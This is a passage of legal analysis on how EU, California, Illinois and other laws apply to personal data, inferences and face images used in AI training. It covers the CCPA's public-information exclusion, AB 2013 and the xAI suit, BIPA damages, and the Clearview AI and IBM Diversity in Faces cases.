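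Makhlouf, Marquez and Basyoni (2026) studied four kinds of attack in *On the Privacy of LLMs*. They found that how well attribute inference works depends on the model and how its developer trained it, whereas extraction of memorised data increased with the model's size and with repetition in the training data. There is therefore no reason to expect that deleting duplicates also makes a model worse at inferring personal attributes. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend monitoring inference as a separate risk.

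Removing names does not solve the problem either. The mention of a hook turn would pass through any filter for names and addresses. According to the 2025 survey, Staab and colleagues gained little privacy from anonymising text before it reached the model, or from training models to refuse. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) uses a more demanding test of anonymising methods than counting deleted names. A model tries to infer the writer's attributes from the text before and after anonymisation, explaining its evidence and rating its certainty on a scale up to 5. Any attributes it can still infer afterwards count as leaks. Developers who describe their training data as anonymised could run the same test.

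Most of the attributes in Staab's experiment, such as age, income and occupation, are outside Article 9, and the accuracy figures don't carry over to illnesses or political opinions. But under *OT*, the legal status of a text depends on what someone can deduce from it, and models have made deduction much easier. A model in 2026 may be able to infer sensitive facts from a 2012 forum post that revealed none to its readers at the time. On a strict reading, the amount of special category data in a fixed dataset grows as models improve.

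### Inferences that a user asks for

A manager might paste a colleague's recent messages into a chatbot and ask whether she is pregnant. The training data may contain nothing about her, in which case rules on scraping and deletion don't help. But the answer is still information about an identifiable person's health, and under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* this is true even if the answer is wrong.

The manager's employer is easier to hold responsible. If the manager asks the chatbot for work purposes, the employer is a controller that has deliberately sought health data, and none of the exceptions in Article 9 is likely to apply. The Omnibus exception wouldn't help, because the data is neither incidental nor residual. If the chatbot's provider is only a processor, the employer remains mainly responsible.

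The law is less clear if a curious neighbour asks the same question at home. The GDPR exempts the neighbour, who is acting for purely personal reasons, but under one of its recitals, companies that provide the means for such activities are not exempt. A provider that decides how a consumer chatbot works and what it does with the text is probably a controller. The provider does not have the woman's consent, and under Article 9 it does not matter that it did not want to know about the pregnancy. Read literally, Article 9 prohibits the answer.

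A court would more likely ask what the provider could reasonably have done, as in *GC and Others*. The EDPB mentions the risk that models infer new facts about people, and its list of measures includes output filters and restrictions on certain prompts. But those measures concern sensitive data left over from scraping, whereas here the user supplied the text, and no EU guidance addresses that case directly. A provider can train its model to refuse questions about the health, religion or sexual orientation of private people, so that it would not answer the neighbour's direct question. The model could still make the same deduction when asked an indirect question, such as which presents would suit her this spring, and use it in its answer without stating it. If users can read the model's reasoning, a filter on the final answer would miss any deduction stated there.

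In California the outcome depends largely on whether anyone keeps the inference. The neighbour is not a business, and a single answer that the system does not store is hardly a profile. But an AI agent that remembers past conversations may store the inference, and agents' memories can leak. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who recovered private information from such memories just by sending queries. If the agent's provider is a business under the CCPA and uses the stored inference to build a profile of the woman, Bonta's opinion would entitle her to see it, though she would first have to suspect that it exists.

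## What California law requires of AI developers

Californians have CCPA rights, including the right to see inferences about them, only against a company that the Act treats as a "business". A developer therefore has to work out whether it is a business, which of its training data counts as personal information, and what it must do with that data. Since January 2026, a separate statute has required developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data.

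### Which developers are businesses

A company counts as a business under the CCPA only if it is for-profit, operates in California, and decides why and how to process residents' personal information. It must also meet at least one of three tests: (1) it has revenue above $26.625 million, a threshold that will next be adjusted in January 2027; (2) it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households a year; or (3) it earns a large enough proportion of its income from selling or sharing data. The second test matters most for small developers. "Sharing" here means passing data to another company for targeted advertising.

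Gathering data does not count towards the 100,000-resident threshold. A start-up with revenue of $5 million could scrape pages about a million Californians, train a model on those pages and stay outside the CCPA, as long as it did not buy the data or sell it on. It would count as a business under the Act if it bought a dataset containing personal information about 100,000 residents. A small subsidiary also counts if a business controls it, shares its brand with it and gives it personal information.

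The Act protects only California residents, but a developer can rarely tell which people in a crawl live there, so applying the same rules to everyone is more practical.

### What "publicly available" means

Besides publicly available information, the CCPA's definition of personal information leaves out truthful information on a matter of public concern, if the business obtained it lawfully. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026), a proposal to narrow the exclusion, reproduces the definition. Information is publicly available in three cases:

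- Government records lawfully make it available.
- The business has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the resident, or "widely distributed media", lawfully made it available to the general public.
- Someone to whom the resident disclosed it has made it available, and the resident "has not restricted the information to a specific audience".

The bill would have deleted the last case, but an Assembly committee held it back on 13 August 2026, so all three remain law.

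Biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge never counts as publicly available. This rule could matter a great deal for image datasets, because few people know that a crawler has copied their picture. The Act defines biometric information as characteristics that someone uses, or intends to use, to establish a person's identity. Its examples include images of faces from which software can extract a faceprint (a numerical description of a face). The opening words of the definition suggest that a portrait counts only when someone means to identify people with it. On that reading, which fits the text better, the rule applies to a developer of face recognition but not to the developer of an ordinary image generator. If every clear portrait counted, no portrait scraped without the person's knowledge would be publicly available.

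### A profile, a leaked photograph and a court record

Suppose a crawler copies the profile of a nurse in Fresno from a professional networking site. If she made the profile visible to everyone, her job, school and city are publicly available and so are not personal information. If the site shows her telephone number only to her contacts, the number is still personal information. The site's terms may forbid scraping, but that has little bearing on whether information is publicly available, because the definition concerns how the information became public, not how the developer copied it.

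If the nurse shares a beach photograph with forty friends and one of them posts it on an open forum, the post does not make the photograph publicly available, because she restricted it to a specific audience. If the crawler finds the post, the developer could still argue that it had a reasonable basis to believe she had published the photograph, since nothing on the forum page shows otherwise. This argument is weak for a bulk crawl, because a developer that copies a billion pages without examining their sources has formed no belief about this one. Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a leaked database on a forum, which nobody lawfully made available, and about a photograph from behind a login. If the nurse had given her friend the photograph without limiting who could see it, the post would have made it publicly available.

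The third item is the judgment in the nurse's divorce, which the county court has put online and which mentions her income and her depression. The CCPA does not cover it because it comes from a government record, and that exclusion includes sensitive information such as her depression. The exclusion would not apply to a sealed filing that leaked, since the court never lawfully released it. Under the GDPR, a developer would need a legal basis for using the judgment and an Article 9 exception for the information about her illness.

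### The dispute over the exclusion

Critics argue that the CCPA's exclusion of "publicly available" information removes most of the law's effect on scraped data. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to rethink the term so that it limits AI built on indiscriminate scraping. One of their cases is a news photograph of a couple, with a caption that names a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the newspaper an interview and submitted the picture. News sites are widely distributed media, so a developer can treat the caption as outside the CCPA, although the student agreed to an article and not to AI training. The CVs in CommonPool raise the same problem. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had records for 70 of the 168 CVs that Hong and colleagues matched to real people, and most of those dated from before 2022, when few people could have foreseen their use in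 AI training. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all the principles behind privacy law, whether or not the pages are public.

The main argument for the exclusion is freedom of speech. The First Amendment strongly protects people who publish truthful information they obtained lawfully. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records. A statute that let people control every public fact about themselves would also burden reporters, historians and search engines. The CCPA separately excludes truthful information about matters of public concern for the same reason.

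The free-speech argument is strongest for court records and news reports, and much weaker for a photograph that a friend passed on. Deleting the third case, as the Senate bill proposed, would therefore have been a relatively safe reform, but it would not have helped the student, whose information came from a news site.

Hong and colleagues also suggest that public information may lose its exemption if a business uses it for a purpose other than the one it was published for. The CCPA's current definition of publicly available information has no such condition. They add that a resident could still ask a business to delete a public photograph. However, the CCPA's deletion right doesn't apply to photographs that meet that definition.

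### Duties for the data that remains

Under California Privacy Protection Agency regulations, a business doesn't have to notify people if it doesn't collect information directly from them, control such collection, or sell or share the information. A developer that scrapes the web for its own training can usually rely on this exemption, but its privacy policy must still describe the categories of information, their sources and the purposes for using it.

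The limits on purpose are stricter. A business may use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to a permitted purpose. That purpose must either match what people reasonably expected or be another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which the business collected the information. Any other purpose requires consent. People's reasonable expectations depend on their relationship with the business, the kind and amount of information, its source, how clearly the business disclosed the purpose, and whether the involvement of other companies was apparent.

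The nurse has no relationship with the developer that scraped her leaked photograph, and nobody told her about the training. Most of these factors therefore count against the developer, which could hardly ask her for consent. The public-data exclusion is very valuable to developers because much of their scraping would probably need consent without it.

A company training on its own users' data has a better argument. One factor in judging compatibility is whether the new purpose is among the Act's listed business purposes, which include improving the company's own service and internal research for technological development. A chatbot provider can argue that training the next version of its chatbot fits. An unrelated product is harder to justify. Under the regulations, for example, the link between the purposes is weak when a cloud storage company uses customers' files to develop a facial recognition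 service.

### Models that can output personal information

The California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) amended the CCPA to state that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, such as compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The law firm McDermott's *California Amends Key CCPA Definitions* describes this as a clarification of the existing definition.

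The amendment concerns the format of information and does not widen what counts as personal information. A senator's voting record is publicly available, so the CCPA doesn't cover it even if a model can output it. If the model can output the nurse's private telephone number, the number is personal information just as it would be in a spreadsheet. The developer of such a model still holds personal information even after deleting the training set.

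The Act does not define "capable", so it is unclear whether it covers a model that produces the number in reply to only one prompt in ten million, or only after an outsider has trained it further. The Act sets no threshold like the insignificant chance in the EDPB's opinion. Courts may read one into it, since otherwise a model could fall under the Act because it produced a string of digits by chance.

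The amendment may also affect companies that license their models. Under the CCPA, selling includes disclosing personal information to another company for anything of value. If a model contains personal information that it can output, handing over its weights for a fee looks like a sale. The developer would then lose the exemption from giving notice and would have to let residents opt out. This reading is untested. Offering a model only through an online interface is less clearly a sale, because the customer receives the model's answers but not the model.

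### The public summary of training data

Assembly Bill 2013, which California enacted in September 2024, applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state. It has no size threshold and covers free systems and open-weight models. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data on their website before they release a system or a substantial update (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The duty also covers releases since 1 January 2022. Systems used only for security or for operating aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to a federal body.

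The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data and the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed any, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. It must also state whether the datasets contain personal information.

That last answer may tell readers little, because the statute uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, which excludes publicly available information. A developer that regards everything it scraped as publicly available could answer "no" for a dataset with millions of names in it. A "yes" is more useful, since a resident or regulator can then ask which information the developer meant.

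xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in late 2025 to stop the law. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, describes its claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would amount to taking its property. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

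On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He treated the summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for the company, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An injunction requires more than a possibility, so the ruling does not mean xAI will lose the case.

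xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out a free-speech argument on California's side. The institute, which litigates for free expression at Columbia University, argues that courts should be lenient with laws that increase the flow of accurate information about products.

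The published summaries are brief. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI's also lists broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Neither lets a person find out whether a particular page about them is in the data, and California law does not expressly require a searchable list. The EDPB recommends a list of scraped web addresses, which would help that person much more.

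### When training requires a risk assessment

Regulations in force since 1 January 2026 require a business to assess the risks to privacy before it starts certain kinds of processing. The California Privacy Protection Agency defines training broadly enough to include adjusting a model's parameters and revising the datasets fed into it. But training an ordinary language model is not on the list. A business needs an assessment if it intends to use personal information to train one of these:

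- a system that makes significant decisions about people without real human involvement
- technology that recognises faces or emotions, verifies identity, or identifies or profiles people by their bodies

Significant decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or health care, but not advertising. A business must also carry out an assessment if it sells or shares personal information or processes sensitive information, which includes the data of anyone it knows to be under 16.

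| What the developer trains | Is an assessment required? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot, on public web pages only | No, if the pages really are publicly available |
| A chatbot, on conversations with users it knows are under 16 | Yes, because the data is sensitive |
| A system that rejects job applicants automatically, on past applications | Yes |
| Face recognition, on faceprints taken from people's photographs | Yes; the regulations use this example |
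| A general model trained on customers' messages, which the developer advertises to landlords for choosing tenants automatically | Yes, because advertising a use counts as intending it |

The definition of "intends to use" also includes permitting others to use the technology in that way. A developer of a general model might therefore need an assessment if its terms let customers reject job applicants automatically. The safer course is to prohibit such uses or do the assessment. A developer that trains a system on personal information and supplies it to another business for significant decisions must also give that business the facts it needs for its own assessment.

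The assessment must name a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too generic. The business must list the minimum information it needs, the sources, the approximate number of people, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. Someone with authority to stop the project must review the assessment. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. This resembles the GDPR's balancing test, except that the business counts benefits to the public as well as to itself.

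A business that began such processing before 2026 and continues it has until 31 December 2027 to complete its assessment. By 1 April 2028, businesses must report the assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027. They send the agency only a short summary, with an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury, but the agency or the attorney general can require them to hand over the full reports within 30 days.

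From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions will also have to tell people in advance, explain how the system works, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a human. These rules cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human judgement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. For example, a manager who approves every rejection without reading the application would not count.

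### Enforcement

The California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorney general enforce the CCPA's rules on training data. Anyone can file a sworn complaint with the agency, which can also investigate and audit businesses. AB 2013 contains no penalties, but according to a legislative analysis, it would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor the training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires.

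As of December 2026, neither the agency nor the attorney general appears to have brought a public case over training on scraped data. The lack of cases is weak evidence that developers comply, because a regulator would first have to show that particular items were not publicly available, and usually can't see the dataset. The risk assessments may help, because a business must record its sources in them, but most developers of general models may never have to write one.

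### Other states and the federal government

Several other states have similar privacy laws, and Oregon's is stricter than California's in requiring opt-in consent for sensitive data, which includes biometric data and all personal data about children. It applies to organisations that handle the data of 100,000 residents, whatever their revenue, and has covered non-profits since 2025. A university group that assembles a web-scale dataset could therefore fall under Oregon's law but not California's.

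Oregon's consent rule may not cover a child's details taken from a public website, because Oregon excludes publicly available information from personal data. Hong and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can avoid the rule this way is therefore too broad, and they concede that a public Instagram profile might count as publicly available. The rule is more likely to apply to a child's photograph that a relative posted for a restricted audience.

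In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws, which stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. xAI has also sued Colorado over its AI Act, and Minnesota over a ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) reports that a judge refused to block the Minnesota law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and that xAI has appealed. All three of xAI's suits rely on the Constitution, not on a federal statute that displaces state law. A Ninth Circuit ruling against AB 2013 would therefore threaten other states' disclosure laws but leave the CCPA's limits on using personal information in place.

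## Photographs, faces and biometric claims

Posting a photograph publicly does not give AI developers general permission to train on it. The permitted uses depend on which law applies, who posted the photograph and whether anyone measures the face in it.

Under the GDPR, a public photograph of an identifiable person is still personal data, so a developer usually has to rely on legitimate interest, and the fact that the photograph is public helps the developer mainly if the person pictured posted it. In California, a photograph that a resident made public mostly falls outside the CCPA. Illinois's BIPA requires a company to have a written release to scan the face in a photograph, whoever posted it, but does not restrict copying the photograph. Texas has exempted most AI training from its biometric law since January 2026, except for systems that identify specific people.

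These privacy laws therefore usually allow an American developer to train an ordinary image generator on a picture that the person in it posted openly. Where the GDPR applies, the same developer has to pass the balancing test. In the EU and Illinois, a public post does not permit building a face search engine from the picture.

A copyright licence does not replace the consent of the person in the picture. Many photographs on the web carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them on certain terms. The photographer grants that licence, so a wedding guest can license a photograph of the bride without asking her.

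### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture, measures it and turns the measurements into a list of numbers, called a template or faceprint. Two photographs of the same person produce similar lists, so a program can find someone by searching for the lists closest to that person's. European and Illinois law treat the template very differently from the photograph.

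Article 4 of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Under one of the recitals, photographs count as biometric data only when a controller processes them by technical means that can identify people or verify who they are. The prohibition in Article 9 is narrower still and covers biometric data only when it is processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

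A developer that stores a million portraits is carrying out ordinary processing of personal data. If it computes a template for each face so that customers can search for people, Article 9 applies. If it computes the same templates only to remove near-identical pictures of one person before training, they are still biometric data, but the developer can argue that Article 9 does not apply because it does not aim to identify anyone. A regulator might reject that argument, since sorting pictures by person is close to identification. Even without templates, a photograph can fall under Article 9 because of what it shows, such as a patient in a hospital bed.

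What a company calls its method does not change whether it processes biometric data. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom and Italy's IrpiMedia, reports that the face search service PimEyes denies processing biometric data and calls its method "photo indexing". But using a picture of a stranger to find other pictures of the same person is hard to describe as anything except identification.

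BIPA covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs and information derived from them. Companies have argued that face templates made from photographs are therefore exempt and that the law covers only scans of people who are physically present. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago rejected this argument. The exclusion for derived information applies only to "biometric information". A face scan is a "biometric identifier", and the definition of that term does not limit how a company obtains the scan. Other judges have followed this reading, so a company that scans faces in downloaded pictures can violate BIPA.

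### What a plaintiff in Illinois has to show

A claim over collection under BIPA requires that a private organisation collected, bought or otherwise obtained a biometric identifier, or information based on one, without both giving the written notice and getting the release that the Act requires. Since August 2024, the release can be signed electronically. Other parts of the Act forbid selling or profiting from identifiers and restrict disclosing them.

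The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that a plaintiff suing under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not have to prove any financial loss. The case was about a boy whose thumbprint an amusement park took for a season pass. In 2023 the same court gave plaintiffs five years to sue.

A developer that scrapes millions of portraits and scans the faces will almost certainly lack the required releases, because it cannot collect one from each person. These lawsuits are therefore usually about whether it scanned the faces at all and whether it did so in Illinois.

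### Counting people instead of scans

The 2024 amendment, which limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection, responded to *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023). The plaintiff, an employee of the restaurant chain, had to scan her finger to use a company computer, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arose with every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion, and the court suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

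Take a company that has scanned 10,000 people 100 times each, which makes a million scans.

| | Negligent violations ($1,000) | Intentional or reckless violations ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting every scan** | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| **Counting every person** | $10 million | $50 million |

The amendment divides the maximum by the number of scans per person, here 100. It has a parallel clause on disclosure, so people whose data the company also passed on may be able to recover a second time, which would double the lower figures. All of these figures are maximums, because the Illinois Supreme Court regards damages under the Act as discretionary.

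It was unclear at first whether the amendment covered lawsuits already under way, but on 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, held that it does. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Brennan, 2026), a truck driver said that the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, that would have come to $7.5 million. Under the amendment he can recover at most $5,000 for those scans.

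The plaintiffs argued that counting thousands of violations as one changes people's rights, and that Illinois does not normally apply such changes to pending cases. The court replied that the legislature had amended only the section on damages, not the companies' duties, and that Illinois courts treat changes to remedies as procedural. It added that nobody had been guaranteed a particular sum, because judges have discretion over damages. That is probably the better reading, although a plaintiff who loses a claim to millions of dollars could reasonably see the change as substantive.

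State courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit's ruling that BIPA's 2024 amendment applies retroactively. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) describes per-scan damages as no longer available in federal courts within the Seventh Circuit. The law firm Thompson Coburn noted after the ruling that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question. Plaintiffs with older claims therefore have a reason to prefer a state court.

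Under the amendment, damages for a scraped dataset should depend much more on the number of people in it than on the number of pictures. Someone whose face appears in 200 photographs could previously have argued for 200 claims. If a developer ran one program over all 200 photographs, that person can now probably recover only once.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has faced challenges under several of these laws. It copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and computes a template for each face. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. The New York Times made the company widely known in January 2020. By October 2025 Clearview said it had collected more than 60 billion images, according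 to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

#### The European fines

Four EU authorities fined the company after finding that it had no legal basis for processing Europeans' faces. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined it separately under British data protection law.

| Country | Fine | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
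| **Italy** | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid in 2025 |
| **Greece** | €20 million (July 2022) | Unpaid in 2025 |
| **France** | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid in 2025 |
| **Netherlands** | €30.5 million (September 2024) | Unpaid in 2025 |
| **United Kingdom** | £7,552,800 (May 2022) | Under appeal in December 2026 |

The Dutch authority found that Clearview had illegally built a database of billions of photographs and converted the faces into biometric codes, as Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports. According to the EDPB, Clearview had also ignored two people who asked to see their data and had not appointed a representative in the EU. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch authority threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued, and that France had added another penalty in May 2023. Austria's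 authority found the processing illegal but did not impose a fine.

Solomon found that Clearview had paid none of its European fines by April 2025. The company has no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty requires American courts to collect European administrative fines. The Greek authority tried to deliver its decision through the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic value and did not expect to be paid. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, arguing that the fines and bans had not worked. Criminal provisions could apply to the company's executives personally, and the Dutch authority has also looked into directors' liability.

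Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no customers or place of business in the EU. Hoan Ton-That, a co-founder and former chief executive, also said that the company could not delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French. This argument holds for bulk deletion but is a weak answer to an individual's request, because Clearview could use its own search engine to find anyone who sends it a portrait. Its opt-out for some American states can work this way.

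Few AI developers could copy this approach, because most of those that sell in Europe have an established presence there. Regulators have collected fines from Google, Amazon and Meta because those companies are established there too.

#### The British appeals

Clearview contested the British fine, the only European penalty it has challenged in court. The dispute concerns the rule that UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled for Clearview. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring by its customers, but thought the processing fell outside the law because those customers were foreign governments, whose activities the law does not cover.

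The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025. It held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring UK residents and that serving foreign police did not exempt the company, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's further appeal on 19–21 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing is related to its customers' monitoring, and whether work for foreign states falls outside the law. The charity Privacy International, which supports the regulator, argues that if Clearview does its own monitoring, the question about foreign states no longer matters, because the company claims no immunity for what it does itself (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test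 of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and says that having to delete the data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). No judgment had appeared by early December 2026, and more than four years after the fine, no British tribunal had decided whether the scraping was lawful.

#### The American settlement

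Clearview reached its first important American settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in May 2022. A permanent injunction barred it from giving private parties access to its database except as BIPA allows, and it had to offer Illinois residents an opt-out. In a separate group of lawsuits, which a federal court in Chicago handled together, plaintiffs sought money on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database.

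The mediator, a retired judge, said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, so the two sides agreed to give the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. The class would be paid when Clearview was sold or listed on a stock exchange. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. At a January 2024 valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $51.75 million. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and every other class member one.

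The district court approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit cancelled that approval on 13 July 2026. Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI* that everyone who had agreed to the deal on behalf of the class lived in one of the four favoured states. Because nobody represented only the people who were to receive a single share, the court could not tell whether the ten-to-one ratio was fair. All eight original representatives had refused the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them.

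The judges did not object to the stake itself. Two members of the class had complained that it tied the victims' payment to the growth of the business that had harmed them. That objection has moral force, but the alternative was probably bankruptcy, in which the class might have received almost nothing. The court also accepted that the settlement did not have to stop Clearview's scraping. The case is now back before the district court, which can consider a new settlement.

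Hamilton's assessment of the claims matters more to other developers than what happens to the settlement. The BIPA claim was the strongest. Claims under the California, New York and Virginia laws were "novel and untested", since none of those laws was written for biometric data. The nationwide claim against Clearview for unjust enrichment was speculative because the company had only scraped and analysed photographs that were already public. An American whose public photograph ends up in a face database therefore has a weak claim in most states, though a new biometric law would change that. New York's senate passed such a bill in June 2026.

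#### Clearview in 2026

Clearview now sells to American government agencies and their contractors. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) describes its use by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which wanted accounts for missing-person investigations. The immigration agency ICE is also a customer, as Techdirt notes. In September the company was testing a tool that starts from a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts (Lacsina, *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*). Courts and regulators in several countries have ruled against Clearview, but it still operates in the United States, where it is based.

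Canada has been more successful in getting Clearview to leave. The company stopped operating there in July 2020, during an investigation by four privacy commissioners. It still disputed Alberta's order to stop collecting residents' images and delete those it had, but the province's Court of Appeal ruled against it on 4 December 2026. Mach (2026) reports in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* that the judges found a sufficient connection to Alberta because Clearview had sold its service there and had built a system that could not avoid collecting Albertans' faces. Courts in Quebec and British Columbia also ruled against the company in 2026.

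### IBM's Diversity in Faces

Clearview made its templates to find people, whereas IBM measured faces to make face recognition fairer to people of different ages, sexes and skin colours. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a research dataset of about a million photographs with measurements of each face, such as the distances between features. The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and had Creative Commons licences. Most of the people in them didn't know about the dataset until NBC News reported on it that March.

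Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, Illinois residents who had uploaded photographs to Flickr, sued IBM in Chicago under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). In September 2020 the judge refused to dismiss the main claims. The photographs' Creative Commons licences did not block the claims, because permission to copy a picture is not the written release that BIPA requires for a scan of someone's face.

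The men also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset, in Seattle. The suits failed in October 2022 because the judge saw no evidence that the companies had done anything important with the dataset in Illinois. An Illinois statute normally applies only to events that take place "primarily and substantially" in the state, and BIPA has no wording that extends it further. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their pictures there, but the companies had obtained the dataset from IBM elsewhere.

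In 2021, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a suit against Clarifai because the court had no jurisdiction over the company. The suit accused Clarifai, an AI company, of building a face database from pictures on the dating site OkCupid.

People who use a company's face tool at home in Illinois are in a much stronger position. Scudder (2025), in *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc*, deals with a class action over an Amazon feature that lets shoppers try on lipstick and glasses virtually. The class consists of people who used the feature while in Illinois after 7 September 2016, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Users Can Proceed With Class-Action Over Virtual Try-On*. The Seventh Circuit upheld the class in December 2025 and again in a decision of 6 March 2026, which ISBA's *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* summarises.

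Plaintiffs and developers disagree about where the violation occurs. Plaintiffs can argue that BIPA requires a company to inform a person and ask for a release, so the failure to do so takes effect wherever that person is. Developers reply that they downloaded and scanned the picture somewhere else. The Ninth Circuit leaned towards the plaintiffs in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), but that case involved Facebook's own users in Illinois. For a developer that downloads a finished dataset in another state, the strongest defence is still that the conduct took place outside Illinois.

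### Texas, photo hosts and recent suits

Texas does not let individuals sue over biometric data, but its attorney general has obtained the largest settlements. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years to settle a suit about Facebook's former practice of scanning faces in uploaded photographs to suggest whom to tag. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, though that sum also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

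| Case | Amount | Who sued |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas v. Meta** | $1.4 billion | State attorney general |
| **Texas v. Google** | $1.375 billion, including other claims | State attorney general |
| **Facebook, face tagging** | $650 million | Illinois users |
| **Google, face grouping** | $100 million | Illinois residents |
| **TikTok** | $92 million | Users |
| **Snap** | $35 million | Illinois users |
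| **Clearview AI** | About $51.75 million, since cancelled | People in its database |

All of these companies had scanned faces themselves, so the settlements are not evidence that training an image generator on the same photographs would have cost as much. Texas's exemption for AI training took effect after both of the state's settlements, and it makes a similar case by the state against an ordinary developer unlikely.

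Photo hosts have become targets for lawsuits because they own large archives that AI developers want to buy. In 2024 Photobucket, a site that was popular in the 2000s, was discussing licences for its roughly 13 billion photographs and videos. It changed its terms and treated users who did not opt out within a set period as having agreed to the use of their pictures, including for biometric purposes. A suit filed in Colorado in December 2024 relies partly on BIPA and seeks to represent both users and people who appear in other users' photographs. The second group has the strongest position because they never had an account and so could not have accepted any terms. BIPA also requires a written release, and an inactive user's silence would be unlikely to count as one.

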